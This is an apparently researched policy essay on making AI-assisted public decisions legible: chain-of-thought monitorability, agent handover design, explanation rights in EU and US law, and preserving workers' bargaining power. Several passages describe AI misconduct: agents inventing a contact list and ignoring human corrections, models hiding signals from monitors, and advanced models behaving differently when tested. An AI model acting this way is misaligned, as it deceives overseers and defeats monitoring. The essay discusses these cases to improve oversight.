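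Written reasoning also becomes less useful if a model can solve hard problems without it or can control what the reasoning contains. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats these two abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported evidence or concerns during 2026 that the written reasoning of their most advanced models was becoming harder to monitor.

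### Design rules for AI agents

An AI agent plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as email or databases, so a reviewer needs to follow the whole course of action, not just a single answer. Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 made legibility one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They defined it to mean that deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders should all be able to understand an agent's plan, its choice of tools and its intermediate steps. They distinguish this from auditability, which requires only that someone can reconstruct what the agent did. A complete log of 40,000 database queries could meet that requirement, but an official could still learn very little from reading it.

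Under the principle, developers build interfaces that combine a summary of the agent's plan, a record of its tool use and a check against the rules into one account. The organisation that deploys the agent decides which actions are serious enough to show users as they happen, since people cannot watch every step.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) proposes giving each audience its own view of the same evidence. In a benefits office, the applicant might see the facts that decided her claim, whether or not the law entitles her to reasons. The official would also see which records the agent consulted and which rule it applied, and the auditor would see the full log. Because all three views draw on the same evidence, the auditor can check whether the applicant's version is true. A simpler view may omit detail, but it must keep the relationships its reader needs.

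Systems of several AI agents are harder to keep understandable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that agents' communication may drift beyond what people can read. Today's models communicate in human language largely because they learned from human texts, but further training for performance may favour signals that are more efficient and less readable. Training agents to score well with a monitor can add to the problem, because it rewards them for hiding what the monitor would flag.

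Reid and colleagues suggest that every handover between agents state the goal, sender, receiver and task in a fixed, readable format. Another system can paraphrase the messages between agents, which would block many hidden signals but not all. Reid and colleagues also advise keeping the monitor's scores out of the agents' training. An office that only buys the agents can impose the format, but it depends on the developers to keep the underlying reasoning readable.

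Readable messages can still mislead. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in 2025 in which four agents were organising an event. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a matching name, which the agents took as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The file name was readable but did not show that the file had no source. Shared files should therefore record who created them and on what evidence.

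### Whether explanations help people catch errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) showed that people can understand a system better without overseeing it better. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prices, while others saw only the results. Those who saw a simple calculation were better at predicting the model's prices. But participants who could see the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as the price it gave an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

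Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge the tone of beer and book reviews and to answer questions from a law school admission test. Participants received advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

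That effect can be hard to see in an overall accuracy score. Suppose an AI system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 72 of the right ones and rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so 77 final decisions are correct. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 81 of the right ones and rejects 2 of the wrong ones, so 83 are correct. An agency that tracked only accuracy would call the explanations a success, although the reviewer now catches 2 of the AI's errors instead of 5.

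More recent human studies have often tested whether people learn from AI assistance. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which people did worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, and one by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which a structured AI tutor helped them learn. Buçinca and colleagues (2026) designed decision support to improve both accuracy and learning, and found that learning improved less consistently than accuracy. These findings matter for keeping reviewers competent, but they don't show whether explanations help people catch an AI system's errors.

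A 2026 British government test measured error detection directly, though with an AI system as the reviewer. According to Exame, the UK's AI Security Institute asked one OpenAI model to flag violations by another in a simulation. The reviewer missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of records or explain why detection fell, and the two models came from the same family, so they may have shared blind spots. In other tests, reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor had missed from the actions alone. The British result therefore shows only that a plausible justification can make a reviewer less suspicious, not that reasoning usually harms detection.

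Explanations are most likely to help when they include details that readers can check. A benefits applicant who reads that the system assumed an income of £2,000 a month can compare that figure with her payslip, which she couldn't do if the explanation said only that the system "considered her financial circumstances". Specific details help officials in the same way, provided they have time to open the file.

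### The objection that superior systems must be incomprehensible

Trying to make AI understandable might be futile for the most capable systems. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* that the qualities that make AI valuable in government also make it hard to govern. A system is worth using because it can weigh more information than any official and find patterns that no committee would see. A law that confined it to reasoning people can follow would rule out some of its best decisions.

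Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why this is a political problem as well as a technical one. Theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and citizens have roughly comparable minds, so that citizens can follow the reasons for a decision and judge whether it was arbitrary. Rost considers a hypothetical superintelligent authority and concludes that institutional design alone could not make up for the loss of reasons the public can understand. Today's benefits software is far from that case, but the argument becomes stronger as the cognitive gap between AI systems and citizens widens.

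One reply is that people do not need to understand how an AI system finds its answers, as long as they can verify them. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 is tedious, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Where no such check exists, people could rely on the system's track record, as they do with a doctor whose methods they cannot assess.

This works only for some decisions. People can check a forecast of next month's claims once the month is over, but a pension reform may take 40 years to show its effects, and no later observation will settle whether it was fair. Rost notes that trust based on a track record requires people who can still judge performance independently, which a large enough gap in ability would undermine. Results can also mislead, as in Christiano's example of videos that look fine when things have gone badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues add that people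 need understanding to decide what they want and to argue about shared priorities, as well as to catch mistakes, and a verified answer does not give them that understanding.

Another reply is to use AI to explain AI. Marwala argues that if AI is powerful enough to make consequential decisions, it is powerful enough to scrutinise them, and that governments should spread access to AI tools for this purpose. Some interpretability methods already turn a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Gurnee and colleagues caution that these methods require more resources than their own method and are more likely to produce content that the activations do not support.

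The explaining system also has to be independent of the system it explains. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a different developer's model may reduce this overlap. But people can test an explainer, as they can a human reviewer, only on cases where they know the answer, and the objection concerns cases where they do not.

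The objection is strongest against a demand that people follow every step of a system's reasoning, but many public decisions require less than that. Much of a benefits office's work is applying rules that people wrote, so it should be possible to explain a sound decision in terms of those rules, however the system reached it. If a system's advantage depends on reasons that nobody can state or test, a legislature has to choose between performance and accountability. Winter (2026) favors accountability in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability. Where officials can neither check the results nor follow the reasons, it is safer to use the system for suggestions and let people decide on grounds they can defend.

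### What funders and regulators can require now

A regulator could start by requiring developers to publish comparable data on written reasoning. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators:

1. whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the model's design
2. how easily a person can read the reasoning
3. how well it reflects the computation behind the answer
4. what share of harmful actions escapes the monitor
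5. how much better the monitor performs with the reasoning than with the actions alone

On the fifth indicator, the British test would have scored minus 32 percentage points.

Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that no company reported all five, but at least one company had reported each of them. The requirement is therefore feasible, though the companies' figures come mostly from private tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat. Publicity alone may not be enough. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had become harder to monitor, drew criticism, and released it anyway. They want evaluators inside the companies, or an independent body, to repeat the audit with deeper access.

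Public agencies can ask for access when they buy a system. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical options for governing AI in use, reports that some providers give customers a model's raw reasoning while others give only summaries. It also finds that monitoring internal activations is still at the research stage, so an agency should not rely on it as its only safeguard.

Funders can test interpretability methods on models with a hidden flaw. Gurnee and colleagues used one that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. A funder could commission ten flawed models and ten sound ones and give them to outside teams, some with access to the activations and some without. If the teams with access found more flaws and raised no more false alarms, the method would have helped. The funder should include some flaws unlike any in the published research, because *The Answer Is Not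 the Argument* (2026) cautions that a planted flaw may not resemble the errors models really make.

| Requirement | Sign that it is working | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning | Evaluators can reproduce the developer's figures | Evaluators receive only summaries |
| Interpretability tests on flawed models | Teams with access to activations find more flaws, without more false alarms | Teams find only the kinds of flaw they expected |
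| Readable handovers between agents | Reviewers can reconstruct a sampled case correctly | Reconstruction takes longer with each update |
| Explanations for officials | Officials catch more planted errors, without more false alarms | Officials accept more advice, right or wrong |

Explanations for officials are the cheapest of these to test. An agency can give all its reviewers the same mix of sound and faulty recommendations under normal time pressure, but show explanations to only a randomly chosen half. If the reviewers with explanations catch 60 of 100 planted errors and the others catch 40, with the same rate of false alarms, the explanations are worth keeping. If both groups catch 40 but the first group feels more confident, the explanations are doing harm, because that confidence may lead the agency to delegate more. The money would then be better spent on giving reviewers more time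 per case. The agency should repeat the trial whenever the developer replaces the model, since explanations that helped reviewers catch one model's mistakes may make the next model's mistakes look reasonable.

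## Making institutions explain their decisions

Experts who fully understand a model can still explain only part of a public decision made with it. In a benefits office, the decision also depends on rules, staff with limited authority, files that may never reach the model, and an appeals procedure. Tallam (2026) therefore argues in *The Khipu Problem* that a system can be explainable while the institution using it remains illegible. An institution is legible if an outsider, such as an appeal judge, can work out from its records what it decided, on whose authority and on what evidence.

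Inca officials kept records on knotted cords called khipus. Many of the cords survive, but the people who knew how to read them are gone. Tallam fears that records of AI use could become similarly unreadable. An agency may store every prompt, database query and approval, yet have nobody who can tell which ones belonged to the same decision.

### Following one refused claim

Suppose a woman with a spinal injury claims a disability benefit. One AI system collects her records, another scores her mobility, and an official approves the result. The refusal letter explains that she scored 6 points when she needed 8, because her records show that she can walk 200 metres. Suppose also that interpretability researchers confirm that walking distance really did produce the score. She now has a true explanation of the model, but she can't tell whether the refusal was correct. For that she needs to know:

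1. **Which rule applied.** The threshold rose from 6 points to 8 in March, and she applied in February.
2. **Who had authority.** An official approved the refusal, but only a medical assessor may set aside a doctor's opinion.
3. **What evidence was in scope.** Tallam separates the evidence a system used from the evidence it could have used and the evidence it could not reach. Her surgeon's report, which explains that walking 200 metres leaves her in bed the next day, was in a hospital database that the system had no permission to open.
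4. **Which version ran.** The supplier updated the scoring model between the draft decision and the final one.
5. **Where to appeal, and by when.**

The first answer alone would win her case, and it has nothing to do with how the model works.

Tallam also distinguishes three kinds of inadequate evidence. If evidence is missing, the reviewer knows what to look for, such as the surgeon's report, and can ask for it. If it is ambiguous, the reviewer has the records but can't tell what they mean. For example, a log may show that the official opened the file without showing whether she assessed it. The remedy is a further review or a formal dispute. The worst case is unreadable evidence, where nothing links the logs into one case and the reviewer can't tell which approval belongs to which claim. Tallam recommends that systems block or restrict a consequential action when they can't keep a readable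 record of it. In a benefits office, that should mean blocking the refusal rather than freezing the claim, because a freeze would harm the claimant for the office's bad records.

*The Khipu Problem* is a conceptual argument and reports no trial of its proposals. An agency could cheaply test whether its own files are legible by giving an outsider 50 closed files and asking them to identify the rule, authority, evidence and outcome in each without calling the staff who handled them. If only those staff can explain a file, nobody will be able to explain it after they leave. A drawback of better-linked files is that they also make it easier for the state to monitor claimants.

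### What the law already requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that a machine made alone and that significantly affects them. The organisation controlling the data normally has a month to answer. For years it was unclear which company had to answer when one calculated a score and another acted on it.

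In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how the scoring worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, the agency could have refused to explain because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have explained because it did not know how the score was produced.

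On 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a formula nor a technical account of every step is enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Someone who gets a bad explanation can complain to the data protection authority or sue, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

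This right applies to automated decisions, so it may not cover an office whose staff really make the decisions themselves. Article 86 of the EU AI Act closes much of that gap. When an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The Act's standard fines don't cover breaches of Article 86, so the penalty for a bad explanation depends largely on national law.

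Article 86 may not have any effect yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review reported that month that the omnibus postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some products, to 2 August 2028. The omnibus does not formally delay Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from those duties. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk appear to be in the postponed chapter, so until December 2027 an organisation could argue that Article 86 does not apply to any system.

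American credit law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" does not count as a reason. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant how to dispute errors. Applicants can sue for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so she may learn that her income was too low for the loan but not how much more she needed.

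### Colorado's unfinished law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* attributes the change to industry opposition and federal pressure, including the federal government's move to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI. The replacement applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It drops the earlier law's annual impact assessments and duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, and focuses on what companies tell people.

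Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a company to explain an unfavourable decision, and the part an AI system played in it, in plain language within 30 days. The company must also explain how to request further details, correct personal data and ask for human review. On request, it must name the system and its developer and identify the kinds and sources of data used. The law covers public benefits as well as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care, but it applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", which leaves some doubt about whether it binds government agencies.

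Colorado's duty applies even when a human makes the final decision (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Colorado's Updated AI Law*, 2026). California's rules start on the same day but are narrower. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they do not apply if a reviewer understands the output, analyses it with the other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Where California's rules do apply, they give people more detail, including the system's output about them.

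Colorado's statute does not itself require a company to give its reasons, so whether companies must do so depends largely on the state's regulations. The August 2026 proposal would have required companies to state the main reasons "with specificity", according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* adds that a company unable to explain those reasons would have been in breach. This would have given employers a strong incentive to stop buying tools that nobody could explain. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* reports that an October draft would also have required companies to disclose any score they used and the data behind it. Colorado adopted final rules in November, so companies should check those rather than the drafts.

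The statute also limits what a person can do with an explanation. A company may withhold trade secrets if it says so. People can have factual errors corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If these rules covered the woman with the spinal injury, she could correct a wrong diagnosis. To challenge the mobility score, she would have to ask for human review, which the company must offer only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

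Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and he must usually give a company 60 days to fix the problem first. The maximum fine is $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). But under a court order in the xAI case, described in Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the attorney general will not pursue violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). A company that sends out useless letters in January 2027 may therefore never face a state penalty for them, even if the law survives.

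The state has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise isn't binding and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. Consumers can also infer from the promise that an ordinary bad explanation will probably go unpunished.

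| Duty | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | What follows a bad explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisation controlling the data, to the person who asks | How it used her data to reach the result | Complaint, lawsuit, compensation or fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system, to the person who asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complaint; penalties depend largely on national law |
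| US credit law | Lender to applicant | Specific main reasons for refusal | Lawsuit, with punitive damages possible |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Organisation using the system, to the person, without a request | The decision, the system's role, and how to seek correction and review | Action by the attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

### Whether companies comply and people benefit

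The best evidence on compliance comes from New York City, which has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring. Employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates before using the tool. The law does not entitle rejected candidates to reasons, so its results are evidence only of whether companies make the required disclosures, not of whether explanations help.

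New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide whether their own tools fall under it. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the company is ignoring the law, has decided that its tool is exempt, or doesn't use one.

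The city's enforcement had the same weakness. The agency responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but a New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in about two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them that it screened them.

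Colorado's October draft tried to avoid this problem. If a decision-maker saw a system's score and the decision matched it, regulators would presume that the score had influenced the decision, and the company would have to prove otherwise. A regulator could also require companies to register every tool they use, including those they consider exempt, and then inspect a random sample.

No regulator appears to publish regular figures on how many people ask for an explanation of an automated decision and then win a correction. The nearest evidence comes from related systems. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those, or about 10 of every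 100 refusals. The refusals that nobody appealed may also include many mistakes, but the 81.7% rate can't simply be applied to them, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

The US Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study of credit reports comes closer to measuring correction. Of 1,001 consumers who reviewed their reports with expert help, 262 disputed something. Most of them, 206, got a correction, but only 129, about half of those who disputed something, saw a change in the credit score that lenders look at. People without expert help would probably have found fewer errors.

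To find out whether its explanations work, an agency should count requests, challenges and successful challenges for every 1,000 refusals. It should also have independent reviewers reassess a random sample of unchallenged refusals. If only 2% of claimants appeal but reviewers find that 15% of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, the low appeal rate is a sign that the explanations are failing, not that claimants are satisfied.

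### Using AI to scrutinise government

People may also fail to challenge decisions because understanding them takes too much time. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI could reduce that time. He describes a trap in which governments need expertise to handle complicated problems, but courts, legislators and citizens can't judge the experts' work. Courts have coped by checking whether agencies followed the right procedure, so agencies protect themselves with longer records, which are even harder to read. When the US Environmental Protection Agency revised one limit on air pollution, it took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule.

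Caputo proposes that agencies publish AI-generated explanations alongside draft rules, with every statement linked to a document in the official record. A chatbot could tell people how a proposal would affect them and help them turn a complaint into an objection that the agency has to answer. Courts and legislators could use similar tools to query the record. AI could also explain individual benefit refusals. The woman with the spinal injury, for example, might learn that her file contained no surgeon's report and that the office had applied a threshold introduced after her application.

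He would add three legal rules:

- A dossier for each AI system would record its purpose, versions, test results and monitoring.
- If an update amounted to changing the rule that the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. An update that made the mobility model twice as strict, for example, should not take effect as routine maintenance.
- Courts would defer to an agency that had audited its system properly, instead of deferring to its expertise.

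The last rule could save a lot of work, because one audit can cover thousands of decisions. But it carries a risk for individuals, because a system that decides 100,000 claims with 98% accuracy might pass its audit and still get 2,000 of them wrong. Caputo recognises that due process requires people to be able to contest decisions about themselves, so the audit would have to supplement appeals.

Caputo acknowledges several risks. AI could hide a political choice behind apparently neutral calculations, which he calls "values laundering", or frame the options to steer public debate. Interest groups could use it to fake public support, and people with better tools could gain more influence than others. He considers AI most promising for routine, high-volume decisions such as benefit claims, and most dangerous for disputes over values, where he thinks it should only clarify the choice that elected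 bodies have to make.

He would make chatbot explanations legally non-binding, so that a chatbot's mistake could not change the law. But then a claimant who missed a deadline because of such a mistake would bear the loss. An AI system that writes refusal letters could also invent a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, so the agency should generate letters from the record of the decision and have auditors test a sample of the stated reasons.

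The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey are more pessimistic. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) summarises their argument that AI erodes the expertise and human connection that give institutions their legitimacy, even when it works as intended. This criticism applies to Caputo's proposal if judges stop reading the documents that the explanations link to. It might then be worth requiring courts to check a random sample of AI summaries against the originals, both to measure errors and to maintain the skill of reading full documents.

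### Law that people can read

An explanation of a decision is of little use to people who can't understand the rule behind it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-drafted legislation could become impossible for people to navigate, and some governments already have rules that could help prevent this. In the United States, the Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly when they explain benefits, services or legal duties. But it does not cover regulations, and nobody can take an agency to court for breaking it.

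France has a stronger rule. Its Constitutional Council has treated the accessibility and intelligibility of law as a constitutional objective since 1999. In December 2005 it struck down a cap on tax breaks as too complex for the taxpayers who had to make choices under it. In 2018 it applied related principles to algorithms. An agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and approval of the person responsible for it, so a responsible person must still know the rule and be able to explain it.

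A readable statute doesn't help much if the software applies a different rule. Suppose the law reduces a benefit for people who live with a partner, and the program treats any adults who share an address as partners. Flatmates would then lose money under a rule that parliament never passed. A requirement for human-readable law should therefore make the published text prevail over the code, and require the agency to publish the points where programmers had to interpret the text.

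Such a requirement can also fail if drafters oversimplify. "The agency shall support those in need" is easy to read, but people can't tell from it whether they will be paid, so whoever writes the guidance or trains the model makes the real decision. Drafters could catch both faults before a vote by checking whether ordinary readers can predict the results of typical cases from the text.

### Reasons without power

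On the leverage account, all of this may achieve very little. The woman with the spinal injury could understand every step of the refusal and still be denied the benefit, because the office loses nothing by ignoring her. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part definition of accountability: someone can see what an authority did, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification fails. A duty to explain mainly provides the first part. In Colorado, an individual who receives a bad explanation can't sue under the new law.

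Explanations might reduce pressure on an institution. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities give reasons they can understand. Abiri considers this part of what makes authority legitimate. But a courteous, well-written letter could therefore also persuade people to accept a wrong refusal. Abiri would combine short letters giving reasons with an impartial review that can correct both the decision and the rule behind it.

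The best reply to the leverage account is that people with little power can use an institution's reasons to get others with more power to act on their behalf. In Idaho, the state cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities using a formula that it at first refused to disclose, calling it a trade secret. Their lawyers obtained the formula through a lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and showed that the state had built it on flawed data. In 2016, after about four years of litigation, a federal judge ruled that the system violated the claimants' right to due process. The claimants had almost no bargaining power of their own. They needed the formula to prove their case and the court to rule against the state.

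Elections are a less precise remedy because they settle too many questions at once to punish one bad decision reliably. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. A parliamentary inquiry exposed the injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned over it the following month. Two months later, the prime minister's party still won the election and gained a seat.

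The reply also weakens as AI systems become more capable. Rost points to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It was no more accurate than untrained volunteers, and only trade secrecy hid its workings, so compulsory disclosure could largely solve the problem. But the most advanced models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and full access to their internals does not solve that. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis, based on six cases rated by one person, but it suggests that requiring explanations can do more for people facing today's benefits and credit systems than it could for people facing a much more capable authority.

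Legislators can strengthen a right to an explanation by making inadequate explanations costly for the institution. For example, a law could delay a benefit cut, and the start of the appeal period, until the office has given adequate reasons. Colorado's October draft contained a limited version of this idea, under which a company would have to pause an unfavourable outcome, where possible, while it corrected the person's data. If an office had to keep paying each person £400 a month until it sent a proper explanation, 10,000 inadequate letters would cost it £4 million a month, which would give it a financial reason to keep readable records. The state would also overpay some people whose benefits it was right to cut, so the law would need to define adequate reasons narrowly enough for an honest office to supply them quickly.

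## Keeping human work necessary

A fine for bad explanations protects claimants only while someone enforces it. People whose work an institution needs are also protected by what the institution would lose if they left. The leverage account's first policy is to preserve this indispensability, which people have when an activity would be impossible or much harder without them.

Governments and unions can keep human work necessary by steering technology towards tools that need a human partner, subsidising employers who keep people, or requiring human staff by law or contract. All three widen the gap between what a firm can do with a worker and without one, but different parties pay for each.

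### Who pays for each method

In the earlier bargaining example, a worker and a firm produced 100 together, the worker could earn 20 elsewhere, and AI raised the firm's fallback to 75. Pay fell to 22.5, and a refusal to work cost the firm only 2.5. Suppose a rule adds 30 to the firm's cost of running without people. The firm's fallback drops to 45, so the two sides together gain 100 − 20 − 45 = 35 by agreeing. The worker gets half of this, so pay rises to 20 + 17.5 = 37.5, and a refusal costs the firm 17.5. The firm's income falls from 77.5 to 62.5, so it would gain 15 by evading the rule.

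If the state instead paid the firm 30 to keep the worker, the worker would be exactly as well off as under the rule, but the firm would get 92.5, because half the subsidy would become profit. A tool that raised joint output to 145 would be better for both sides.

| | Worker's pay | Cost to the firm of a refusal | Firm's income | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 22.5 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 0 |
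| Tool that needs a human partner | 45 | 25 | 100 | Any research funding |
| Subsidy of 30 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 92.5 | 30 |
| Rule that costs 30 to break | 37.5 | 17.5 | 62.5 | Enforcement |

Only the rule leaves the firm worse off than no policy. A government could offset that loss by charging the firm 15 if it runs without people and paying it 15 if it keeps them. The worker would still earn 37.5 and the firm would be back at 77.5, so it would have no reason to lobby against the package as a whole. It would still gain by taking the subsidy and dodging the charge.

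### Steering technology towards human partners

In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz judge whether an invention is good for workers by how far it complements labour, how much the affected workers earn, and how large a part labour plays in making the goods involved. In their model, steering innovation towards such inventions is more beneficial where the social safety net works badly. As technology devalues labour, the benefits of steering first rise, but beyond a threshold they fall and redistribution becomes the better policy.

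In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed taxing labour and equipment more equally. Suppose a worker costs 100 in wages and 15 in payroll tax, while a machine that does the same job costs 110 and is barely taxed. The firm saves about 5 by buying the machine, even though the machine costs 10 more than the worker before tax. They also proposed funding research into tools that complement workers, and building expertise inside government so that public schools and health programmes can judge such tools before adopting them.

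Drago and Laine call their version of this policy "diffuse". In *The Intelligence Curse* they point out that an AI agent combines abilities such as setting goals, planning and acting, and that developers don't have to put them all into one system. A company could sell software that plans a delivery route but leaves the dispatcher to set priorities and deal with blocked roads. They also want models that small businesses can easily adapt to their local knowledge, and interfaces that let people direct AI quickly enough to keep up with it.

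Drago and Laine admit that such tools may favour the most talented people and widen income gaps. But they argue that states would still have a reason to invest in people even if only a small fraction remained economically relevant, because nobody knows in advance who will be exceptional. That might keep states funding education, but it would give the average worker little bargaining power.

A funder also needs to know whether a product complements people, since developers can advertise almost any product that way. The developer could report what a person achieves with the tool and what the tool achieves alone. In the example, those figures are 145 and 75. The gap of 70 is the same as the gap between 100 and 30 before AI arrived. If an update raises the tool's solo result to 120 but the joint result only to 150, the gap shrinks to 30 and the product has become a substitute for people. The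 developer should repeat the test with every major update, especially if it can train the tool on records of how people use it.

### Paying for human participation

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue progressively and using part of the money to subsidise human participation in key sectors. A government could, for example, pay care homes for each hour that a trained person spends with residents, though someone would have to check the hours. Paying per employee would be riskier, because a home could collect the money for people who only watch a screen.

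The size of the subsidy needed depends partly on how much people want to work. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. A third valued their work mainly for its own sake, and this attachment was spread evenly across income groups. The offer was hypothetical, and the answers concern jobs people already have. Someone who values a job for its contribution to society may feel differently about one that exists to attract a subsidy.

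The survey supports using subsidies to preserve the purpose and company that people find at work, which a cash income can't fully replace. It gives less support to subsidies as a source of leverage. Workers can't credibly threaten to leave if their employer knows they would stay on almost any terms. Subsidised workers also depend on the government that pays the subsidy, so their position is secure only while voters or unions can punish the government for ending it.

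### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have won unusually detailed requirements. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), halted container traffic with a three-day strike in October 2024. The six-year contract that followed lifts the top hourly wage from $39 to $63, and Fortune (2025) reported that nearly 99% of the votes were in favour. It runs until 30 September 2030. The text published by USMX, the employers' alliance, includes these terms:

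- Employers may not use fully automated equipment, meaning equipment "devoid of human interaction", or operate ship-to-shore cranes remotely.
- Each newly deployed yard crane must have at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. The operator may work remotely but must control the container as the crane loads or unloads a ship or truck.
- Employers may not use automation or AI for clerical work. Clerks must check every truck movement through the gate live, not from a recording.
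- An employer must notify the union before buying new technology and negotiate the staffing. If they can't agree within set periods, an arbitrator decides.

Because of the arbitration clause, the union can delay most new technology but can't block it indefinitely. Only the outright bans are firm, and they expire when the contract does.

An employer that breaks the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers, however many machines are involved. A terminal that ran 20 cranes without operators for one eight-hour shift a day would save about $10,000 in basic wages at $63 an hour, enough to cover the fine, and a larger terminal could save more. The contract therefore also lets the union withhold labour if an auditor finds a violation and the employer refuses to acknowledge it.

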